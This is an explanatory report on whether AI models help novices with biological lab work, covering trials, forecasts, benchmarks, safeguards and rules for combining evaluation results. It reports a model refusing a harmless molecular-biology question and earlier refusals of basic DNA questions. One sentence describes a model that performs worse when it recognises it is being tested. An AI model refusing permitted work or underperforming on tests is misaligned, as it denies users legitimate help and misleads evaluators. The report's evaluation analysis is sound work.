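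Manual skill only partly explains the trial's result, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as getting this step right, but many of them had ordered several wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate for the practical work was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

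The recount makes it plausible that poor advice from the models caused many failures, but it cannot show how many of the people with bad plans would have failed in the laboratory anyway. SecureBio also has a stake in the dispute, since it built the benchmark whose relevance the trial had cast doubt on, and several of its staff worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues. Its researchers had already argued in October that biosecurity specialists rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a protection (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, 2026). One of the trial's funders, the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, had a stake too, although funders had no authority over the design.

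Novices may also have failed to get the best answers the models could give. In the computer-based study, models alone often outscored novices using them, by 60.5% to 42.2% on LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But heavier users in the trial did no better at cell culture, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

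These two findings are compatible if the models' answers were better in one setting than in the other, since deferring to a model helps when its advice is right. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice in a laboratory may not discover such an error for days.

The studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only participants who completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on two of those tasks, but fewer of its members completed all three. If two more had done so, the AI group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%.

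### How much uplift the laboratory result allows

A result that is not statistically significant can be compatible with a large effect. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They estimate that, because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

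To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They added this analysis because the completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered outcome, but it is a better guide to the size of the effect than a comparison of four people with five.

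The other study's odds ratio must be converted before it can be compared with this estimate. At a starting accuracy of 5%, its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to accuracy about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high. The two ranges overlap only between 2.4 and 2.6. The studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because the laboratory trial never showed that AI was useless. But mid-2025 models probably did help novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work.

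The verdict depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. The laboratory trial puts the models of mid-2025 below a fivefold threshold, since the whole interval lies below five, but it is inconclusive if the threshold is a doubling. Anthropic used a fivefold threshold in a 2025 trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Ho and Berg could not work out what that threshold meant, because the group with internet access alone had scored 25%, and five times that would be 125%.

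A trial large enough to rule out a doubling would be expensive. If AI makes no difference and 6% of people in each group finish, researchers would need about 500 people per group for a four-in-five chance that the interval would exclude a doubling. That is more than six times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had.

### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the trial's results came out. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

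The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be. Allowing for sampling error, the completion rate in the AI group was unlikely to be above about 13%, less than half the median forecast. They may have been less wrong about how much AI would help. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for that effect.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would have risen to 0.7% under a hypothetical future trial the forecasters had also considered, in which 25% of the AI group and 5%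 of the internet group succeeded.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Much of the disagreement is therefore about things that trials of novices don't measure, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak and whether they could obtain materials and a laboratory.

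### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics object that trials of novices test the wrong people. A person with some training can ask a model better questions and notice when an answer is wrong, so trained people should benefit from a new model before novices do. Past attackers also had training. The biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, included people with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government scientist. If a company waits for novices to succeed in a trial, it may recognise the risk late.

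The case for testing novices is that people without training outnumber biologists by more than a thousand to one. AI that made even a small share of them capable could therefore add more potential attackers than AI that made biologists more effective. Which group matters more depends on how much AI helps each, and the laboratory trial measured only novices.

Righetti, a senior author of that trial, acknowledges in his article for METR that the trial covered only one threat. He wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now because those studies will be harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. Experts also differ so much in experience that two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable unless they were large. One remedy is for each expert to do one task with AI and a similar task without it.

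### Using trials to check benchmarks

Even a good trial takes too long to inform every release decision. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and preparing it had taken four people more than a year. Righetti proposes that developers keep testing every new model with benchmarks, and that independent teams run a trial about every six months to find out what the benchmark scores mean in practice. He sees the shortage of teams able to run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

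The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its benchmarks suggested, a company can tighten the safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot take back the model's weights (the files needed to run it) once it has published them. METR's Righetti also excludes cases in which intolerable harm could occur between trials.

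Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described tests of novices with newer models as future work. They found that 2026 models handle badly worded questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Both findings suggest greater uplift. The forecasters expected only a little more; their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

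Benchmarks from 2026 do not settle the matter either. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. Results were much weaker in Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026), which gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to apply.

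*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a related weakness. Models reasoned comparatively well from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but did worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks, partly because benchmarks built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A company could support either verdict by choosing among these tests. All of them test AI agents working alone, so they don't measure what a novice could do with the same models.

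### Safeguards when nobody can rule out danger

AI companies had to act before any of this evidence existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic did not say the model could do this. It called the protections "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg). OpenAI took a similar step when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Google also strengthened its precautions that year. According to Hindustan Times, all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

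Under this standard, a company restricts a product until it has evidence of safety, whereas it would normally wait for evidence of danger before restricting it. If a benchmark and a trial conflict, the safeguards stay on, because one credible result of danger means the product could still be dangerous. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon. These positions are consistent because a lack of strong evidence of danger does not show that a model is safe.

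A company may never be able to switch the safeguards off. A trial of several hundred people could rule out a doubling of success among novices, but only for the models it tested, and newer ones would be on sale by the time the results appeared. Anthropic did not relax its position after the laboratory result of February 2026. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached the threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

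The safeguards may also be less effective than the burden they impose suggests. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, so the ordinary safeguards of the time hardly hindered novices who had hours to work. The result is only weak evidence about Anthropic's stricter protections, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4.

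Biologists with harmless questions bear much of the burden of refusals. In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick asked several models to research how a method for preparing clinical samples works (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert in the subject, graded the best two open-weight models above Opus 5. The test used a single question, and a model that answers a harmless question might still refuse a dangerous one. Constantinides and Quick also report earlier refusals of basic questions about DNA, in the same week that Claude freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses.

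False alarms like these are one reason Righetti at METR wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Using them early gives developers time to learn from customers and reduce wrongful refusals. Until these refusals become less common, Constantinides and Quick advise biologists whose work might trigger Claude's filters to have a second model ready.

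## Rules for combining several test results

An institution can choose among five main rules for combining several test results, and the rules differ in how they treat conflicting results. One rule is to keep safeguards on after a single credible sign of danger, as Anthropic did.

- *Any-trigger.* The institution requires safeguards if at least one test shows danger. In a conflict, the verdict of danger prevails.
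- *All-trigger.* The institution requires safeguards only if every test shows danger. In a conflict, the verdict of safety prevails.
- *k-of-n.* The institution requires safeguards if at least *k* of its *n* tests show danger. A majority vote, such as two out of three, is the best-known version.
- *Weighted total.* The institution multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and compares the total with one threshold. A good result on one test can then make up for a bad result on another.
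- *Strict order of priority.* The institution ranks its metrics and follows the highest-ranked one. It looks at a lower metric only if those above it are tied or inconclusive.

Doctors have long faced the same choice. In medicine, the any-trigger rule is called "believe the positive" and the all-trigger rule "believe the negative" (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*).

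### Two tests of 1,000 systems

Suppose a regulator must judge 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are dangerous. It has two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Assume for now that, among dangerous systems and among safe ones, a mistake by one test does not make a mistake by the other more likely, so the tests err independently within each group.

Each test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous systems. The second test flags 80% of the 80 that the first one flagged, which is 64, and 80% of the 20 that the first one missed, which is 16. The first test alone flags the other 16 of its 80, which leaves four that neither test flags. The same multiplication with a 10% false alarm rate gives the results for the 900 safe systems.

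| | Both tests flag | Only one test flags | Neither test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous systems | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| 900 safe systems | 9 | 162 | 729 |

The rules differ only in what they do with the middle column. Any-trigger restricts all 194 disputed systems, while all-trigger releases them.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-trigger | 0.96 | 0.81 | 4 | 171 |
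| All-trigger | 0.64 | 0.99 | 36 | 9 |
| Strict priority for one test | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20 | 90 |

With two yes-or-no tests, the other two rules add nothing. One-of-two is the same as any-trigger, and two-of-two is the same as all-trigger. A weighted total is always equivalent to one of the three rules in the table, depending on the weights and threshold.

### When to act on a conflict

Of the 194 disputed systems, 32 are dangerous. That is about 16.5%, compared with a base rate of 10%, so a conflict between these two tests is mild evidence of danger. Conflicts are more common for dangerous systems because each test is more likely to miss a dangerous system (20%) than to flag a safe one (10%).

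Whether 16.5% justifies safeguards depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Restricting all the disputed systems causes 162 false alarms and prevents 32 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 162/32, or about 5.1, times as harmful as a false alarm.

Comparing the total losses of the two rules gives the same condition, because the rules treat every other system alike. The total loss is 4*w* + 171 under any-trigger and 36*w* + 9 under all-trigger, so any-trigger has the lower loss when 32*w* is greater than 162.

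For two equally good, independent tests, the general formula for the break-even value is

*w* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × [specificity × (1 − specificity)]/[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)],

where *p* is the base rate. The answer is very sensitive to *p*. If 30% of systems are dangerous, any-trigger is the cheaper rule once a miss costs more than 1.3 false alarms. If 1% are dangerous, a miss has to cost more than 56. Böttcher and colleagues conclude that all-trigger offers a good balance of predictive values for rare diseases, and any-trigger for common ones. Their comparison does not put a price on the errors, however. For a rare danger that could kill thousands of people, *w* may be so large that any-trigger is still the better rule.

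A regulator of AI has to settle both numbers by judgement, but the formula is still useful because it shows what preferring one rule implies. Someone who thinks 1% of systems are dangerous and still wants the any-trigger rule must consider a miss at least 56 times as bad as a false alarm.

Strict priority is never the best rule when the two tests are equally good. Its weighted error total, 20*w* + 90, is exactly halfway between the totals for the other two rules, so one of them always has a lower total unless all three are equal. Priority makes sense when one test is clearly better. Suppose the regulator replaces one of its tests with one that has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. If only the better test flags a system, safeguards are worthwhile when a miss is more than 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If only the weaker test flags it, a miss has to be more than 21 times as bad. For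 any value of *w* between those two figures, the regulator should follow the better test and ignore the other.

### Running the tests in sequence

Regulators can save money without changing the error rates by running the second test only when it could change the decision. Under the any-trigger rule, the 170 systems that the first test flags need no second test, so the regulator runs 1,830 tests instead of 2,000. Under the all-trigger rule, only those 170 systems need a second test, and the total falls to 1,170.

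Because all-trigger saves so much more, an institution can end up using it without deciding to. A developer might run a cheap benchmark on every model, commission a laboratory trial only for models the benchmark flags, and add safeguards only if the trial confirms the danger. Each step sounds reasonable, but together they amount to all-trigger. In the example, 20 dangerous systems would never reach the second test, however good that test was.

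### Adding more tests

Under an any-trigger rule, which restricts a system if any test flags it, adding a test raises the chance of catching a dangerous system but also of restricting a safe one. If each test passes a safe system 90% of the time and the tests are independent, a safe system has a 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing all *n* tests. With five tests, that chance is 59%, so the regulator restricts 41% of safe systems.

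| Number of tests | Any-trigger: sensitivity | Any-trigger: specificity | At least two flags: sensitivity | At least two flags: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 81.0% | 64.0% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 72.9% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 59.0% | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 34.9% | Almost 100% | 73.6% |

The later tests add very little safety. Among the 1,000 systems, the fifth test prevents about 0.13 misses and adds 59 false alarms, so under any-trigger it is worth including only if a miss is at least about 460 times as bad as a false alarm. An institution can keep any-trigger and raise the threshold for setting off each test. Five tests would clear 90% of safe systems if each had a specificity of about 98%, but thresholds that high would also make each test miss more dangerous systems.

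Another option is to require more than one flag. Requiring two flags out of three gives a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 97.2%, both higher than a single test's. It also gives a lower weighted total of errors than requiring one flag or three, for any *w* between about 0.6 and 23. The regulator can run two tests on every system and use the third only for the 194 systems on which the first two disagree. The required number of flags has to rise as tests are added, because with ten tests the two-flag rule restricts a quarter of safe systems.

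With three or more tests, a weighted total can express rules that a simple count cannot. Böttcher and colleagues looked for the best ways to combine three rapid COVID-19 tests with sensitivities of 68% to 75%. One of the efficient rules was to diagnose an infection if the Siemens test was positive or if both of the others were. This is equivalent to giving the Siemens test two points and the others one each, then diagnosing an infection at two points or more. The Siemens test gets more weight because it produced almost no false alarms. If the tests were independent, this rule would find 84.6% of infections and wrongly flag only about three healthy people in 100,000. Diagnosing an infection when any of the three tests was positive would find 97.5% of infections but wrongly flag 1.3% of healthy people.

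Such weights are defensible because published studies of patients had already measured each test's error rates. AI developers rarely have such figures, so their weights will depend more on judgement. Averages and majority votes also have problems, including voting paradoxes.

### When tests make the same mistakes

The figures so far assume that the tests are independent. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (Newman and Kohn, 2018), a textbook chapter on diagnosis, suggests that most tests probably are not. AI tests can share errors. Two benchmarks may draw on the same textbooks, or two evaluators may use the same model to grade answers. A model that performs worse whenever it recognises a test may get past both tests.

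Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 for independent tests and 1 for tests of equal quality that always err on the same systems. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the correction for both any-trigger and all-trigger. The correction is the correlation multiplied by 0.8 × 0.2 for dangerous systems, or by 0.9 × 0.1 for safe ones. It is added to the chance that both tests are right and to the chance that both are wrong.

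With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, the correction for dangerous systems is 0.08. This raises the chance that both tests flag a dangerous system from 0.64 to 0.72 and triples the chance that both miss it, from 0.04 to 0.12. The correction for safe systems is 0.045, so the chance that both tests clear a safe system is 0.855 and the chance that both wrongly flag it is 0.055. The any-trigger rule, which flags a system if either test does, now has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.855. The all-trigger rule, which requires both tests to flag it, has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.945.

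The correlation halves the second test's value. Under any-trigger, an independent second test finds 16 of the 20 dangerous systems that the first one missed, but adds 81 false alarms. The correlated test finds eight and adds about 40. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the second test's net benefit, measured in false alarms, falls from 79 to 39.5. In general, when the correlation is the same for dangerous and safe systems, the share of the value lost equals the correlation.

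| Correlation | Disputed systems | Misses under any-trigger | False alarms under any-trigger | Chance of danger when both tests clear a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 4 | 171 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 146 | 8 | 151 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 12 | 131 | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 49 | 16 | 110 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |

Conflicts become rarer as the correlation rises, but a disputed system is just as likely to be dangerous. At a correlation of 0.5, 16 of the 97 disputed systems are dangerous, which is still 16.5%, and the break-even value of *w* is still about 5.1. Passing both tests, however, becomes weaker evidence of safety. A regulator who wrongly assumes independence will think that a system both tests have cleared has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is about three times as high. An institution that worries only about conflicts will overlook this, since correlated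 tests produce fewer of them.

The result is worse if the tests share misses but not false alarms, as one would expect if some dangerous models can recognise tests. With a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous systems and none among safe ones, the second test finds only eight more dangerous systems but still adds 81 false alarms. Using it under any-trigger is then worthwhile only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, twice the earlier figure.

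### How strongly real tests are correlated

Dependence between tests can greatly change the combined result. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 1,309 patients in Oxford who had symptoms and took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests had been independent, the any-trigger rule, which counts a patient as positive if either test is positive, would have had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 81%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first and flagged 48 more people without cancer, so sensitivity stayed at 90% and specificity was 86%.

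With only ten cancers, the interval for that sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%, so the repeat test may have some value that the study could not detect. The correlation of 0.48 among healthy patients is based on far more people.

Results from different test products are not necessarily independent. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine COVID-19 antibody tests. When one test detected an infection, another was on average about 40% more likely to detect it than its overall sensitivity would suggest. The tests' correct negative results looked almost independent, but they would have looked much the same even if they were dependent, because the tests had specificities of 95% or more.

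Language models also share errors, which matters to evaluators who use several as graders. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are correlations between sizes of error, so they cannot go straight into the formula for yes-or-no verdicts, but they suggest that a second model adds much less than a second person would.

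Choosing better models, or models from different companies, does not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

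Adding many more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

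The best second test is one that fails in different circumstances from the first. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that, under an any-trigger rule, tests that tend to miss different dangerous systems find more of them than independent tests would. A laboratory trial may therefore add more to a written benchmark than another written benchmark does, even if the trial is no more accurate.

If nobody knows the correlation, the regulator can still calculate limits on the errors. With the two tests in the example, any-trigger will miss between 0 and 20 of the dangerous systems and wrongly flag between 90 and 180 of the safe ones. Adding a second test under any-trigger therefore never increases the number of misses, and at worst it doubles the false alarms.

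### Drug trials: every endpoint or any one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses several of these rules and chooses between them according to the disease, as its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains. An endpoint is an outcome by which a trial judges a drug, such as survival or pain. The company must show that the drug works, so requiring success on every endpoint is a strict rule. One failed endpoint is enough to block the drug, just as one flag is enough under any-trigger.

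The FDA recommends requiring success on every endpoint when a drug that helped with only one aspect of a disease would not count as effective. A migraine trial, for example, may require that the drug relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light, within two hours. This rule makes effective drugs more likely to fail. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, its chance of detecting both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A larger trial with about a 90% chance of success on each endpoint raises the chance of detecting both to about 80%.

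Some have proposed relaxing the significance threshold for each endpoint from the usual 5% to 6% or 7% to make up for the lost power. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on an aspect of the disease that the agency considers essential. The same objection applies to an AI developer who wants easier thresholds because its system must pass several tests.

For other diseases, success on any one endpoint is enough. A burn treatment might close wounds faster or reduce scarring, and either would help patients. But testing several endpoints gives a useless drug several chances to succeed by luck. The chance of a false success is 2.5% with one endpoint, about 7% with three independent endpoints, and about 22% with ten. The trial therefore needs a statistical correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted error rate by the number of endpoints, so with two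 endpoints each is allowed a 1.25% chance of false success instead of 2.5%.

A company can also test its endpoints in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. It then needs no correction, but the outcome depends on the order. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint clearly fails (*p* = 0.59), so the second doesn't count, despite a strong result (*p* = 0.001) that would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction.

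Finally, a trial can merge several outcomes into one, such as the first heart attack, stroke or death. This makes rare events easier to study but can hide a treatment's effect on the most serious outcome. In a trial of a kidney drug, 52% of the first events were a doubling in the blood level of a substance that indicates poor kidney function, while 29% were deaths. A drug could reduce the total by preventing the milder events without preventing any deaths, so the FDA wants trials to report each component separately.

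Whichever rule a company uses, it has to choose the endpoints and the method of analysis before it sees the results. If it could pick the rule afterwards, it could choose whichever one its results satisfied, and the error rates above would no longer hold.

### "One out, all out" in European water law

European environmental policy has long used the any-trigger rule. The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires governments to class each lake, river and stretch of coast as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. Anything below "good" needs restoration. The European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface water bodies* explains that the worst result among all the elements assessed determines the class, a principle called "one out, all out". The reasoning is precautionary, since damage to one part of an ecosystem suggests that something is wrong with the whole.

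In *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (2015), Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues compared "one out, all out" with averaging, using data on five groups of organisms, from microscopic algae to fish, in ten Polish lakes. Averaging gave nine of the ten lakes a better class. The researchers then simulated 10,000 new sets of measurements for each lake, with realistic random error, and counted how often the class changed.

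The total number of changes did not differ significantly between the rules, but their direction did. "One out, all out" more often placed a lake in a class that was too low, which can waste money on restoration. Averaging more often placed it too high, which can leave a damaged lake without help. Noisier measurements also made "one out, all out" stricter, because any one of the five results could lower a lake's class if it was low by chance. The noise had no significant effect on the error rate under averaging.

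These results measure how stable each rule's classifications are. Because nobody knows a lake's true status, Moe and colleagues counted a simulated class as wrong if it differed from the class that the same rule gave on the original data. The study therefore cannot show which rule describes the lakes better. Some outside evidence suggests that "one out, all out" is too strict. It rated Estonia's two largest lakes "moderate", while experts thought they were probably "good". But experts' impressions are also a metric, and experts may overlook damage to a less visible group of organisms.

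The alternatives have weaknesses too. EU guidance allows countries to leave out an element with very uncertain results, but that element may be the one most in need of protection, and a government that always ignores it may stop monitoring it. The choice of weights can also decide the outcome. Results for one lake, Dąbrowa Mała, ranged from high to poor. Giving less weight to bottom-dwelling invertebrates such as insect larvae, one of the two groups rated poor, moved the lake from "moderate" to "good", which removed the need for restoration. Moe and colleagues warn that people could manipulate weights to get the result they want, and call for guidelines on setting weights.

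Governments can also publish how uncertain a verdict is. Britain's Environment Agency has to report the risk that a body of water is in the wrong class, and its *ROMANSE User Guide* describes a spreadsheet for calculating it. Without changing the class, this figure helps officials tell a lake that clearly fails from one that narrowly fails, and take more samples from the second before spending money on it.

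### Pass rules for several exams

Exam boards face a similar problem when a qualification has several papers. Researchers in educational testing call a pass rule "conjunctive" if candidates must pass every paper, and "compensatory" if a high mark on one paper can make up for a low mark on another. Conjunctive rules suit decisions in which wrongly accepting someone has serious consequences. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) attributes that conclusion to Hillel Einhorn's 1970 research on how people make judgements.

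Suppose a well-prepared candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of three exam papers, a badly prepared one has a 30% chance, and luck affects each paper independently. If candidates must pass all three, 73% of the well-prepared ones and 3% of the badly prepared ones succeed. Allowing one retake per paper raises those figures to 97% and 13%. If the board averages the marks instead, and the random part of each mark follows a normal distribution, the figures are about 99% and 18%.

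Averaging exam scores helps well-prepared candidates because good and bad luck partly cancel out. That is an advantage if the exams measure the same ability, but a serious fault if they measure different abilities and the job requires all of them. For example, a trainee pharmacist who cannot calculate a dose should not qualify, even with excellent marks in chemistry and communication.

The same distinction can guide the choice of rule for AI systems. Three tests of how well a model answers virology questions all measure the same ability, so an average or a two-of-three rule will remove some of the noise. A virology test and a hacking test measure separate dangers, and a model's weakness at hacking doesn't make its help with a virus any safer. Any-trigger is the natural rule for separate dangers, with thresholds high enough to keep the combined false alarm rate tolerable.

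## How averages and majority votes can mislead

When a regulator uses a vote or an average to settle conflicting verdicts, the answer can depend on how the regulator words the questions or scales the scores. These choices have no bearing on how dangerous a system is.

### Three evaluators and one decision

Suppose a regulator considers a model's risk unacceptable only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards fail. Three evaluators examine the same model, and each reasons correctly from their own findings.

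| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards fail? | Risk unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator B | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the evaluators think the model has the capability, and most think its safeguards fail. If both are true, the risk is unacceptable, yet most of the evaluators consider it acceptable. A regulator that published all three majority views would contradict itself, even though each evaluator's own views are consistent.

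Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the example of three judges who must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. They also show that a third condition can widen the split between the votes on the conditions and the vote on the conclusion. Suppose a risk is unacceptable only if three conditions hold, one of which is that attackers can get access to the model, and each of three evaluators denies a different condition. A majority then accepts each condition, but all three evaluators think the risk is acceptable.

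Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't help. Suppose each "yes" in the table stands for 90% and each "no" for 10%, and the evaluators treat the two conditions as independent. Averaging their estimates gives 63% for each condition, and multiplying these gives a 40% chance that the risk is unacceptable. But A's estimate of that chance is 81%, and B's and C's are 9% each, for an average of 33%. With a threshold of 35%, the two ways of averaging give opposite verdicts.

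### Voting on reasons or on results

If the regulator takes votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion itself, it restricts the model and can give consistent reasons for doing so. The developer also learns that it has to repair the safeguards. But the regulator overrules two of its three evaluators on the question that matters most.

The outcome also depends on how the regulator divides up the question. If it had asked only whether an attacker could get dangerous help from the model as released, the same evaluators would have cleared the model by two votes to one. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which questions should serve as premises. Voting on premises can also tempt evaluators to misreport their findings. Evaluator B, who trusts the safeguards, could get the model cleared by falsely reporting that it lacks the capability.

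A vote on the conclusion gives B no such incentive and respects each evaluator's overall judgement, but it leaves the regulator without an agreed reason for the decision. It can also miss dangerous models more often than a vote on each condition. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of being right about each condition, and all their errors are independent. The table shows how often each kind of vote would lead to a restriction.

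| True state of the model | Vote on conditions | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Has the capability, and safeguards fail (dangerous) | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of the two conditions holds (safe) | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither condition holds (safe) | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions reduces misses from about 30% to 20% of dangerous models, but causes more false alarms. The least favourable case for this method is when every safe model meets one of the two conditions. Even then, if 10% of models are dangerous, voting on the conditions is better when a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

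Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, found more generally that voting on premises is always better than voting on the conclusion if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. If only the final answer matters, voting on premises is usually better, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) extended the analysis and also favoured voting on premises when the reasons matter.

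An AI regulator should care about the reasons for a verdict because they affect later decisions. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, but its safeguards work. If evaluators clear the model because they think it lacks the capability, the verdict is correct for now, but the developer may then remove the safeguards as unnecessary.

An FDA advisory panel was similarly split in October 2014 over Watchman, a heart implant for preventing strokes. According to Healio's *FDA advisory panel split on revote for LAA closure device* (2014), the panel voted 12–0 that the implant was safe, 7–6 that it was not effective, and 6–5 that its benefits outweighed its risks. The manufacturer announced the result under the headline *FDA Advisory Committee Panel Votes In Favor Of The WATCHMAN*.

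These questions are less tightly linked than the evaluators' three. Someone can find the evidence of effectiveness inadequate and still think the likely benefit is worth a small risk. The result is also possible without anyone having changed sides. The vote on effectiveness was tied 6–6 until the chair voted against the device, and the same six members could have supported it on the last question, where one member abstained.

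### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

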